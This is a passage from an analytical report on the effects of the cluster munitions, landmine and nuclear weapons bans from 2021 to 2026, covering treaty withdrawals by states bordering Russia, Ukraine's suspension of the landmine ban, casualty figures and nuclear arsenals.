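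The year's delay is some evidence of stigma, because Biden's officials knew that the decision would be unpopular with allies. But the allies' objections did not stop the transfer once the shortage of shells became serious.

### Thailand and Iran

Thailand fired cluster munitions into Cambodia during a border conflict in July 2025. Its army said it had aimed only at military targets. Thailand's only earlier use of the weapons was in a 2011 border dispute with Cambodia, and it had since voted for the yearly UN resolution supporting the ban, most recently in December 2024. Cambodia reported further attacks in December 2025, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Urges CCM to Condemn Thailand’s Use of Cluster Munitions* (2025). A Cambodian official later put the total at six to seven million submunitions, but this figure is very large and comes from one side of the conflict.

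Cambodia has not joined the treaty either, but it thought the members' disapproval mattered enough to ask them to condemn Thailand.

Iran used cluster munitions repeatedly against Israel in 2026. The National (2026) reported that three of these attacks killed at least eight people and injured dozens. The Monitor received reports of Israeli or American use in Iran that year but could not verify them.

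### New production and a Turkish deal

The United States is also buying new cluster munitions. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make them for the US Department of Defense, five years after announcing that its last known manufacturer had stopped production. The Monitor has found signs that the United States intends to resume its own production. Textron's exit left the country without a domestic supplier for about a decade, but it did not prevent the government from buying the weapons abroad.

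In August 2026 the State Department notified Congress that Türkiye wanted to transfer old American-designed weapons to Ukraine. The notice, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), lists 2,524 M26 rockets and 47,000 artillery shells of a type that American forces retired in 1994. Türkiye needs American consent for the transfer, and according to the notice, the U.S. government is "prepared to authorize" it. Including 70 ballistic missiles that Human Rights Watch also counted, the package contains more than 10 million submunitions. The notice gives $256 million as the equipment's approximate original value, not its sale price, although news reports described a $256 million deal.

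Türkiye had earlier said that it would not transfer cluster munitions, according to bianet's *Türkiye misket mühimmatı transfer etmeyeceğini açıklamıştı, Ukrayna için ABD’den izin istedi* (2026). *Ankara ‘incompetence’ exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine* (Nazli, 2026) reported that Congress let the period for objections pass without formal opposition and that talks were continuing in late August. The notice names a Bulgarian company among the intermediaries. Bulgaria is a member of the treaty, which obliges it to stop companies under its jurisdiction from taking part in banned transfers. If the deal goes ahead, Bulgaria's response will show how seriously it takes that duty.

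### Casualties and excuses

The Monitor recorded 314 deaths and injuries from cluster munitions in 2024 and 1,063 in 2025. Ukraine accounted for 927 of the 2025 casualties. Attacks in Ukraine and Myanmar caused 946 of the 2025 casualties, and duds caused the other 117.

Some of the increase may come from more complete records. The 2024 total left out military casualties, and about 40 attacks in Ukraine that year had no casualty count. But civilians made up 87% of the 2025 casualties whose status was known. If that share holds for all 2025 casualties, civilian casualties nearly tripled.

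Like the landmine figures, the total rises and falls with a few wars and does not measure how many attacks the treaty prevented. It was 1,172 in 2022, the first year of the full-scale war in Ukraine. The figures do show that the treaty did not protect people in countries where both sides, or the government, rejected it.

Statements by states that use cluster munitions are some evidence that the weapons still carry a stigma. Vladimir Putin said in July 2023 that Russia had not used them in Ukraine, despite more than a year of documented attacks. Myanmar's army has dropped a locally made cluster bomb since 2022. Its diplomats told a UN investigator that the weapon did not meet the treaty's definition, although Myanmar has never joined the treaty. Governments do not usually deny using ordinary artillery. These officials evidently expected disapproval, but found it easier to deny using the weapon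 than to give it up.

Even the United States' verbal support for the ban has weakened. It had previously abstained on the yearly UN resolution on the ban, but in December 2025 it voted against for the first time, alongside Russia, while 138 states voted in favour.

### The Vientiane conference

The treaty's members met in Vientiane, Laos, from 14 to 18 September 2026 for a review conference, which they hold about every five years. Laos has more unexploded submunitions than any other country, and American aircraft dropped them more than fifty years ago. The members agreed on a new five-year action plan under which they should pay more attention to environmental and climate risks when they clear land, according to CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026).

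The conference also condemned any use of cluster munitions by anyone, a Cambodian official told Agence Kampuchea Presse. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' July draft of its *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026) expressed regret over Lithuania's withdrawal in 2025, the first by any member. It also acknowledged that new members were joining more slowly than expected and promised to "foster the stigma" against the weapon.

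Members had made much the same condemnation at their 2015 review conference in Croatia, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Denounce Cluster Munitions Use*. Their 2015 declaration named eight countries where use had been reported, including Syria and Ukraine. The July 2026 draft expressed concern about recent allegations in "Africa, Southeast Asia and the Middle East" but named none of the states that had used the weapon.

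## Withdrawals from the two bans by states near Russia, 2025–2026

Between March 2025 and February 2026, five countries that border Russia left one or both of the two bans. Lithuania left both, and Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland left the landmine ban. No member had left either treaty before. All five had followed the landmine rules for more than a decade, so their departures show how members of such a treaty behave when they fear an attack by a state outside it.

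### How a member can leave

Article 20 of the landmine ban, in the text published by the UN's mine action service (UNMAS), lets any member withdraw. The government must notify the other members, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and fully explain its reasons. The withdrawal takes effect six months later, but if the country is in an armed conflict on that date, it stays bound until the conflict ends. The cluster munitions ban, in the United Nations text, has the same conditions, and neither treaty allows reservations.

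The wartime condition stops a member from leaving the ban during a war, when it most wants the weapon, so a government that expects a war has a reason to leave early. The five states left while they were at peace, but Ukraine was already at war and could no longer do so.

### From Lithuania's first exit to Poland's

Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 that it was leaving the cluster munitions ban, and its exit took effect on 6 March 2025. It was the only one of the five countries that had ever joined that treaty.

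Twelve days later, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine ban. They argued that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces should be free to use new weapons to defend the region. Finland's prime minister made a similar statement in April, according to Abramson. By the end of June, all five parliaments had approved withdrawal. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) describes the procedures as formal but rushed.

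| State | Treaty | Notice given | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions ban | September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Landmine ban | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmine ban | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmine ban | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

### The military case and the objections

Finland's government said it had decided to withdraw on the basis of "Finland's defence needs in the deteriorated security environment", in a statement carried by the Counter-IED Report. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, who oversees the Finnish army's engineers, said in an interview in Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) that one reason for leaving was what Finnish officers had learned from Ukrainians about the types of mine in use and their effect on the fighting.

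Ukraine's foreign ministry put the argument in terms of fairness. It said Russia's mass use of mines since 2022 had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor", according to Ukrinform's *MFA explains Ukraine's decision to withdraw from Ottawa Convention*. The asymmetry is real, but an enemy's use of mines does not by itself make them useful to the other side, because they would still have to slow an attack.

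Some evidence suggests that they do. In the summer of 2023, dense Russian minefields helped to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive. But the minefields also contained anti-tank mines, which the treaty does not ban, so it is hard to tell how much the antipersonnel mines added. Even the region's soldiers had disagreed about this, as was clear when the Latvian commander dismissed mines in 2024.

Campaigners argued that the mines have almost no military value. The charity Humanity & Inclusion, in *Ukraine announces departure from Ottawa Treaty*, asserts that many reports show landmines are no longer effective in modern warfare, and that more than 84% of their victims are civilians. Human Rights Watch pointed out that authorities in Finland and Poland still receive requests to clear explosives left from the Second World War. A group of 101 Nobel laureates, including Lech Wałęsa, a former president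 of Poland, warned against the withdrawals. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, was "gravely alarmed", according to *UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk Gravely Alarmed By Steps To Withdraw* (2025).

The campaigners' casualty figures are a poor guide to what would happen in Finland. Many of the victims lived in countries such as Myanmar and Syria, where troops and armed groups left mines around villages and farms. The Finnish army will lay no live mines in peacetime and will train with harmless dummies, Colonel Mikkonen said in the interview that Demokraatti published. Mikkonen also said that after a war the army would know where its mines were and could clear them.

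That is harder to do than to promise, because shelling can scatter mines and destroy the records of where they were laid. Still, most of Finland's mine accidents after the Second World War happened in Lapland, which retreating German troops had mined. A Russian invasion would probably leave mines in Finland whether or not Finland belonged to the treaty. Finnish mines would endanger Finns, as the objectors say, but they would probably add much less danger than the worldwide figures suggest.

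### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree proposing that Ukraine withdraw from the landmine ban. Under Article 20 a withdrawal would not have taken effect until the war ended. Human Rights Watch called the proposal a symbolic move "to gain political cover", and noted that Ukraine had been using antipersonnel mines since 2022.

Parliament then voted to suspend Ukraine's participation until the war was over, a step that the treaty does not mention. The measure received 299 votes and needed 226, according to China Daily's *Ukraine suspends participation in Ottawa Convention on landmine ban* (2025). The government's one-sentence notice to the UN, reproduced in the United Nations' *C.N.385.2025.TREATIES-XXVI.5 (Depositary Notification)* (2025), suspends the treaty from 17 July "in accordance with" the Vienna Convention on the Law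 of Treaties but doesn't name an article.

According to Human Rights Watch (2025), Ukraine's own law relies on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers a fundamental change in the circumstances on which a state's consent to a treaty depended.

In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), Robert Kolb, a professor of international law in Geneva, examined possible justifications for the suspension. One could argue that a state's right to withdraw from the convention includes the milder step of suspending it. But the conditions for withdrawal would then apply to suspension, so Ukraine's would take effect only when the war ended.

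The general law of treaties gives Ukraine little more basis for suspending the mine ban. A state can sometimes suspend a treaty because another member has broken it, but Russia never joined the mine ban. Even if it had, the Vienna Convention would not allow Ukraine to suspend humanitarian rules in response to a breach. A state can also suspend a treaty that has become impossible to carry out, but Ukraine can still fight without antipersonnel mines, though doing so may put it at a disadvantage.

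The remaining ground is Article 62, whose conditions no international tribunal has found to be met since the Vienna Convention took effect. Ukraine could argue that it joined on the assumption that it would never have to fight a mine-laying invader while unable to use mines itself. But the members promised never to use mines "under any circumstances", and a ban on using a weapon is mainly a rule for wartime. Kolb considers the argument "quite uncertain" but not hopeless. Even if it were sound, Ukraine could not suspend the treaty simply by announcing it, because it would first have to follow a procedure involving the other members.

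Campaigners express less doubt. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) argues that Article 62 does not apply to armed conflict at all. Five disarmament coalitions and 77 other organisations called the suspension unlawful in the *Joint Civil Society Statement on Ukraine’s Unlawful Suspension of the Mine Ban* (SNHR, 2025).

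Austria, Belgium, Colombia, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland were among the governments that formally objected, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. Objecting was awkward for governments that support Ukraine. Switzerland, for example, condemned Russia's invasion and its use of mines and acknowledged how hard Ukraine's position was, but declared that the suspension had no legal effect.

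The treaty's members met in Geneva in December 2025 for their annual meeting, which Ukraine did not attend. After difficult negotiations, they declared in the final report that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation", and they called on Ukraine to keep engaging with them. The declaration makes it harder for another member at war to claim a right to suspend the treaty. It did not change what happened on the battlefield, and the 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor again found that Ukraine had used mines.

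### New mines, few sellers

Of the five countries that left, Finland has published the most detailed plans. Its army wants to buy a million antipersonnel mines from Finnish manufacturers for about €100 million. Finland finished destroying a stockpile of the same size in 2015. Some of the new mines would sit on or under the ground and explode when stepped on, while others would be mounted above the ground, on trees for example, and explode when someone pulls a tripwire. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) links the programme to Russia's military build-up along NATO's northern flank.

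Finland wants to start producing anti-personnel mines in 2028. In October 2026 it had signed no contracts and was still finding out which companies were interested. Mikkonen said that about half a dozen Finnish firms had the capacity, and that the army was buying at home partly because it had little choice. Most of the countries Finland buys arms from still belong to the mine ban treaty and cannot make the mines. The United States, South Korea and Israel, which also supply Finland, have long been outside the treaty.

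So the ban made it harder for Finland to get mines even after it left. If production begins on schedule, it will start about two years after Finland's exit. But the shortage of foreign sellers is also pushing Finland to build an industry it did not have as a member. Mikkonen thought Poland and the Baltic states might be interested in Finnish mines, and the army wants to keep that capacity for the long term. If the factories open, the next country to leave will find a supplier more easily.

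Poland, which finished destroying more than a million mines in 2016, has been consulting manufacturers about deliveries of millions more. Geekweek Interia's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony* reports that the Polish company Belma wants to make them. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported in late November that Poland and Finland were still planning production on that scale. Lithuania also intends to make mines. There is no confirmed report that any of the five states has laid antipersonnel mines since leaving.

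The withdrawals also create a problem for allies that remain in the landmine ban. Three of them, Canada, Germany and Britain, lead the NATO forces stationed in Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia respectively. The ban forbids helping others to use mines and, unlike the cluster munitions ban, has no article on joint operations with non-members. A Canadian officer in Latvia could therefore face legal trouble for helping to plan a minefield. Global Rift reports that Canada still calls the treaty "a core priority" but has not made clear how it will deal with allies that plan to lay mines.

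### A collapsing norm or one frontier

Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, an editor of Landmine Monitor, said that a few states had "concretely" threatened the treaty's continued health, according to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit 4-year high, driven by conflicts in Syria, Myanmar* (2025). The withdrawals could be the start of a general collapse, or they could be confined to states along Russia's western border while the treaty holds elsewhere.

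The membership figures support the second reading. Five states left the landmine ban and Lebanon joined, so membership fell only from 166 to 162, which is still more than 80% of the world's states. No country outside the region has followed the five, and no country has followed Lithuania out of the cluster munitions ban.

Some of the new members are better evidence of the norm's strength than others. Tonga and the Marshall Islands, which joined in 2025, had no plausible use for mines. Lebanon is more significant because its only land neighbours, Israel and Syria, are both outside the treaty. It accepted a disadvantage much like the one Finland and Poland had decided not to accept. It also stood to gain, because it has mined land to clear and members can ask each other for help. Kolb worried that countries might be discouraged from joining treaties they could not leave during a war, but that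 condition did not stop Lebanon.

Norway, the only other NATO member with a land border with Russia, signalled that it would stay in the landmine ban, according to Practice Source's *Ukraine Symposium*, so a border with Russia was not enough to make a government leave. But Norway had less ground to defend, since its border is only about 200 kilometres long and Finland's is more than 1,300. It also had more of its reputation at stake in the ban, because it had hosted the negotiations that produced the treaty.

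The other members reacted less strongly than one might expect from their number. In June 2025 they spent five hours discussing the exits in Geneva, where a group of African countries led by South Africa asked the five departing states to reconsider, but none did. By December at least 22 members had expressed deep concern, according to Human Rights Watch (2025), which means most had not done so publicly.

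States at the December meeting expressed "regret" and called the exits a setback, while some delegations acknowledged the departing states' security concerns. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the wording was too weak. The departing governments had a legal right to leave, as Canada did when it left the Kyoto Protocol, so the other states could do little except criticize them. Several of the strongest critics, such as New Zealand and Austria, had no hostile army on their borders.

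Most states still backed the UN resolution on cluster munitions in December 2025, even though the United States switched to voting against it. The landmine ban has also had trouble outside Europe. During border fighting in July 2025, Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow member, of planting antipersonnel mines. Cambodia denied this, which suggests that the accusation still carried some shame.

Even the countries that left the mine ban have not started treating mines as ordinary weapons. They gave notice and waited the required six months, and Finland says it still supports the treaty's humanitarian aims. The evidence so far suggests a regional loss more than a general collapse. But the five countries left because they came to expect an attack by a state outside the treaty that used mines freely, and a member in any region might well do the same in that position.

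## The nuclear weapons ban since it took force in 2021

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has never had a member with nuclear weapons, so it can reduce arsenals only by influencing states outside it. By contrast, several countries that left the landmine ban had destroyed large stockpiles while they were members.

### From the humanitarian conferences to a treaty

Nuclear diplomacy had mostly concerned the balance of forces between nuclear-armed states. In 2013 and 2014, a group of governments tried to shift attention to what the weapons do to people, much as campaigners had done with landmines. Norway held the first conference on these effects in Oslo in March 2013. Mexico held the second in Nayarit in February 2014, and Austria held the third in Vienna that December.

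Doctors and relief agencies told the delegates that they could do very little after a nuclear explosion. Norway concluded in its summary of the Oslo meeting that no state or international body could cope adequately with the immediate emergency. IPPNW (2026), an international federation of physicians, still argues this, noting that the Hiroshima bomb destroyed 42 of the city's 45 hospitals.

The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France stayed away from Oslo, though the Americans and the British came to Vienna. Austria promised there to help "fill the legal gap", meaning the lack of a treaty banning nuclear weapons like those banning biological and chemical ones. More than a hundred governments endorsed the promise. The UN General Assembly voted in December 2016 to open the negotiations that produced the treaty the following July. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons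 (ICAN), a coalition of non-governmental groups, won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its part in this, twenty years after the landmine campaigners won theirs.

### What members promise

Article 1 bans members from ever developing, testing, making, possessing, transferring, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. They also may not help or encourage anyone else to do these things, or let another country station nuclear weapons on their land (*NPT Briefing Book 2026*).

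The bans on stationing and encouragement matter most to allies of the nuclear powers. If they joined, Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye would have to send back the American bombs they are widely believed to host. The treaty does not forbid a military alliance with a nuclear-armed state, but a treaty member that asked its ally to threaten nuclear retaliation on its behalf would probably be encouraging a banned act. So a NATO country that joined would at least have to renounce the nuclear part of the alliance's strategy.

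The treaty allows no reservations. A member can leave if "extraordinary events" endanger its supreme interests, but it must give twelve months' notice, twice as long as under the landmine ban. As under that ban, a member that is in an armed conflict when the notice period ends stays bound until it is no longer in one.

### Two ways in for a nuclear-armed state

A nuclear-armed state could disarm first and then join. It would have to cooperate with inspectors verifying that it had irreversibly ended its weapons programme. It would also have to accept monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

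A nuclear-armed state could also join before disarming. It would have to take its weapons off operational status immediately, submit a plan within 60 days for destroying them, and negotiate a binding timetable. The drafters left the final deadline to the members' first meeting, held in 2022. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, that meeting gave nuclear-armed states that join ten years to destroy their weapons, with a possible extension of up to five years, and gave host countries 90 days to remove another state's weapons.

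Either way, a "competent international authority" would negotiate the details and verify the disarmament. The treaty leaves the choice of authority to its members. They set up a working group on it in 2022, according to ICAN's *First Meeting of States Parties*, but had still not chosen one in 2026. If a nuclear-armed state joined before they chose, the UN Secretary-General would have to call an emergency meeting.

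The treaty's members have not yet chosen an authority to verify that a nuclear-armed state has dismantled its weapons. The IAEA seems the obvious candidate, but it ordinarily tracks nuclear material. Checking that a warhead is real, and then that technicians have dismantled it, could expose design secrets that a nuclear power may not lawfully share with other countries. The lack of an authority has had no practical effect so far, because no nuclear-armed state has tried to join. But a government considering joining could not find out who would inspect its weapons, or how.

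### Who has joined

The treaty took effect on 22 January 2021, 90 days after its fiftieth ratification. It had 75 parties and another 26 signatories when its first review conference opened in November 2026, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together, the parties and signatories make up just over half of the world's countries, but the landmine ban has more than twice as many parties as the nuclear ban.

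None of the nine nuclear-armed states has signed the treaty, and neither has any NATO member. Japan, South Korea and Australia, the other countries that the United States openly promises to protect with its nuclear forces, have not signed either. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017 but decided against signing it, and joined NATO in 2024. Switzerland also voted in favour but has not joined the treaty.

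A few parties to the ban have defence treaties with nuclear powers. The Philippines and Thailand are American allies, although the United States has not declared a nuclear guarantee for either. Kazakhstan belongs to the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led alliance whose founding treaty promises military help without mentioning nuclear weapons. Countries whose security policies openly depend on nuclear weapons therefore seem to stay out of the ban. South Africa is the only party that once built its own nuclear weapons, and it dismantled them before negotiations for the ban began. Critics say the members gave up nothing by joining.

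### The NATO members that stopped coming

Countries outside the treaty can attend its meetings as observers, which lets American allies show interest without accepting any obligations.

The treaty's members first met in Vienna in June 2022, five months late because of the pandemic and a crowded diplomatic calendar (Erästö, *The first meeting of states parties*). Russia had invaded Ukraine four months earlier and begun making nuclear threats. The members condemned all nuclear threats without naming Russia, and their declaration called nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, a "fallacy" (Reaching Critical Will, *States parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, 2022). They also adopted a 50-point action plan (Hernández and Kimball, *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty*, 2022). Four NATO members, Belgium, Germany, the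 Netherlands and Norway, attended as observers. Germany told the meeting that it could not join because the treaty conflicted with its membership in a nuclear alliance.

The Netherlands did not return for the next meeting, in New York in late 2023. There, the members agreed to consult one another about the security threats nuclear weapons posed to them. They wanted to challenge the security case for deterrence by arguing that deterrence endangers countries that never chose it.

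By the third meeting, in March 2025, the remaining three had stopped coming. *TPNW States Confront Escalating Nuclear Dangers* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that Albania attended for one day, but the United Nations' *Draft report of the third Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists no NATO member among the 31 observers. A NATO diplomat told a Hiroshima newspaper that the allies had consulted one another and decided to skip the meeting. That week, President Emmanuel Macron offered to discuss extending France's nuclear protection to other European countries, which were starting to doubt America's.

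Attendance is only a rough measure of a government's opinion of the ban, since even among its 73 parties, only 55 attended in 2025. But the NATO allies observed when doing so carried little risk, and they stopped together as they came to rely more on nuclear protection. The countries that left the landmine ban that year were also responding to Russia, although unlike the NATO observers, they gave up a binding commitment.

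### The 2026 review conference

The first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). The newspaper counted 75 parties, 26 signatories and 46 observers, for a total of almost 150 countries. That total is probably too high, because signatories have attended earlier meetings as observers, so some countries may be counted twice.

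The parties adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Consensus is much easier to reach when the governments that would object are absent. In the declaration, the parties again rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They expressed alarm at new types of weapon and at talk that might normalize their spread. They also warned about AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons and detect attacks, and called on nuclear-armed states to keep those systems under human control.

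The most practical decision was to create a scheme to help people harmed by the more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions. The UN will match affected communities with governments, charities and others that offer money or help. Articles 6 and 7 of the treaty oblige members to care for victims under their jurisdiction, to clean up contaminated land where they can, and to help each other do so. Members include Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested, and Kiribati, where Britain and the United States did.

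The parties postponed a permanent trust fund that they had been working on for years. *Steps Towards a Voluntary Trust Fund* (Khotcholava 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, had examined ways to set it up. Money is a problem because the countries responsible for nearly all nuclear tests have not joined the treaty. Article 7 makes a state that has tested nuclear weapons responsible for helping the parties it harmed, but only if it is a party itself.

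ICAN's executive director, Melissa Parke, argued that the conference had still influenced the nuclear powers. Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its test veterans the week before. During the conference, France had moved to compensate more victims in Algeria and French Polynesia, through what ICAN describes as a vote in the National Assembly. The timing suggests some influence, but veterans and islanders had been pressing both governments for decades, and neither step affects their nuclear arsenals.

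### Arsenals and spending

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the world had about 13,080 nuclear warheads when the treaty took effect and 12,241 at the start of 2025. Little of the decline was due to the ban. It came from Russia and the United States dismantling retired warheads, a process that began decades before the treaty. Over the same four years, China's arsenal grew from about 350 warheads to at least 600. In November 2026, the president of the UN General Assembly said the world total, still above 12,000, would probably start to rise, allAfrica reported.

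ICAN estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent $72.6 billion on their nuclear arsenals in 2020 and just over $100 billion in 2024. Inflation accounts for roughly half of the increase. All nine are modernising their forces.

Individual decisions are more telling than the totals. In March 2021, less than two months after the ban took effect, Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads, after earlier planning to cut it to 180. In 2023 Russia announced that it was stationing nuclear weapons in Belarus, an arrangement that Article 1 of the ban forbids to members. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026 with no successor. There is no visible sign that the ban made any of these governments hesitate.

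Even some of the treaty's supporters accept that it has had too little effect on nuclear-armed states. The Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement to the review conference, credits the treaty with reinforcing norms against nuclear threats, use and testing, but concludes that it "has not put adequate pressure" on these states to disarm.

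The best evidence that the ban has had any influence on nuclear-armed states is a statement by the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, Russia and China. In November 2022 its leaders declared that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons was "inadmissible". The ban's members had condemned all such threats five months earlier, and the G20's host, Indonesia, had signed the treaty. But the leaders were also reacting to Russia's threats, and might well have chosen similar words without the ban. Another small success is an independent UN scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. Ireland and New Zealand, both members of the ban, proposed the panel, and the General Assembly approved it even though Britain, France and Russia voted against it.

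### Banks and pension funds

Some investors treat the ban as a reason to avoid companies that make nuclear weapons. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its holdings in such companies, citing changes in society, including internationally. Campaigners took this to mean the treaty, which had been adopted six months earlier. The treaty did not start the practice, though, since Norway's state pension fund had begun excluding these companies more than a decade before ABP's announcement.

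PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, counted 338 financial institutions with substantial links to nuclear weapons companies in its 2021 report and 260 in its 2025 report. The remaining investors still held about $514 billion in the companies' shares and bonds, more than PAX had found a year earlier. Shares in arms makers had risen sharply after the invasion of Ukraine, and rising prices make excluding them more expensive for a fund.

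Divestment also puts little pressure on nuclear weapons makers. Western contractors have guaranteed customers in their own governments and can borrow from lenders that have not divested. In Russia, China and North Korea, state enterprises build the weapons, so European pension funds have no shares in them to sell.

### Parliaments and public opinion in allied countries

Parliaments in several allied countries considered the treaty. After a petition with more than 40,000 signatures, the Dutch parliament pushed its government to attend the 2017 negotiations, where the government cast the only vote against the treaty. Germany's governing parties promised in their 2021 coalition agreement that the country would observe the first meeting of the treaty's members, and it did.

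Australia has come closest to changing its position. The Labor Party resolved in 2018 to sign and ratify the treaty once in government. After it took office in 2022, Australia began abstaining on the yearly UN resolution supporting the treaty instead of voting against it. By 2026 Australia had still not signed. It continued to send observers and planned to have the deputy speaker of its lower house attend the 2026 conference, according to the Japanese campaigner's newsletter *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* (Kawasaki 2026).

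Public support for the treaty can be much stronger than official support. For *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2020), Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,333 people in Japan. About 75% supported the treaty, 17.7% opposed it and 7.3% were undecided. A majority in every demographic group supported it.

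In an experiment within the survey, the researchers randomly assigned some respondents to see arguments a government might make against the treaty, or to learn that other people opposed it. Because assignment was random, any difference from respondents who saw neither should come from the message itself. Both the policy arguments and the social pressure lowered support.

The same three researchers ran a similar experiment on a representative sample of Americans, published as *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022). The US government had been trying to discredit the treaty, and the researchers wanted to know which messages would turn people against an idea that most of them liked. Support again started high, but opponents' arguments and information about which groups opposed the treaty could reduce it, as in the earlier experiment.

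These studies are good evidence that many people like the idea of a ban, and fairly good evidence that their support is not firmly held. Few voters choose a government on this question. Respondents also had little reason to think about what their country would do without nuclear protection, and such circumstances can change quickly. In 2021, most Germans wanted American nuclear weapons removed from Germany. In June 2022, a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, a poll for the German broadcaster ARD found 52% in favour of keeping them.

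Japan's government has not followed public opinion. It did not attend the 2025 meeting, even though a group of Japanese atomic bomb survivors had won the Nobel Peace Prize a few months before. By late 2026, according to Kawasaki, Japan was debating whether to relax its long-standing refusal to let nuclear weapons into the country.

### The quarrel over the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear powers' main legal objection is that the ban undermines the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The NPT has 191 parties, according to a United Nations press release. It recognises the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France as nuclear-weapon states. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and under Article VI all members must pursue negotiations on disarmament in good faith.

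In October 2018 the five NPT nuclear-weapon states jointly declared that the ban contradicted the NPT and risked undermining it. They added that it would never bind them and could not contribute to customary law, apparently to qualify as persistent objectors. Two years later, as the ban neared its fiftieth ratification, the United States wrote to governments that had ratified it and urged them to withdraw, which suggests that it did not consider the ban harmless.

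Critics point to Article 18, which protects members' duties under older agreements only where those duties are "consistent with" the ban. This seems to rank the ban above the NPT. In practice the two rarely conflict. The NPT permits five states to have nuclear weapons but requires no state to have them, so a country without them can obey both treaties.

Critics also say the ban's inspection rules are too weak, because they do not require every member to accept the IAEA's most intrusive standard, the Additional Protocol. The NPT does not require this either. Under Article 3 of the ban, a member that had accepted stricter inspections when the ban took effect must keep them.

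The political objection, that a ban puts more pressure on open societies than on closed ones, is harder to answer. Campaigners can lobby members of parliament in Germany and Australia, but not in North Korea. If the treaty ever persuaded a nuclear power to disarm, it would more likely be Britain than North Korea. Critics also fear that a rival forum will draw effort away from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose meetings the five nuclear powers it recognises do attend.

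Supporters reply that the five nuclear-weapon states had neglected Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for decades, and that a ban is a way of carrying it out. They can cite the International Court of Justice, which advised in 1996 that the duty to negotiate disarmament includes a duty to reach a result. The United States has moved further from that reading. Its closing statement at the 2026 review conference said that the NPT was "not the nuclear disarmament treaty", according to InDepthNews (2026).

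That conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) traces the collapse mainly to one sentence, which said that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president decided there was no consensus and never put the text forward.

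The earlier failures had similar causes. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and Russia objected in 2022 to wording about a Ukrainian nuclear power plant that its troops had occupied. The ban did not exist in 2015, and it did not cause the breakdown in 2022 or 2026. Delegates at the 2026 conference barely mentioned it, according to IPS (2026). Any damage the ban is doing to the NPT has not yet appeared in the disputes that stop NPT members from agreeing.

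Flatoff and Kimball report that at the 2026 conference the five nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. After five years of the ban, they were no more willing to accept such commitments. The final draft did mention the humanitarian and environmental harm done by nuclear testing, a subject the ban's members had promoted for years, but the conference did not adopt the draft.

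## The Kyoto Protocol after the United States stayed out

The countries that joined the Kyoto Protocol produced much of the greenhouse gas pollution it limited, so the treaty could achieve something even if no other country changed its behaviour. Because governments publish their emissions every year, economists have also been able to estimate its effect more directly than anyone can for treaties on landmines or nuclear weapons.

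### Targets for industrialised countries only

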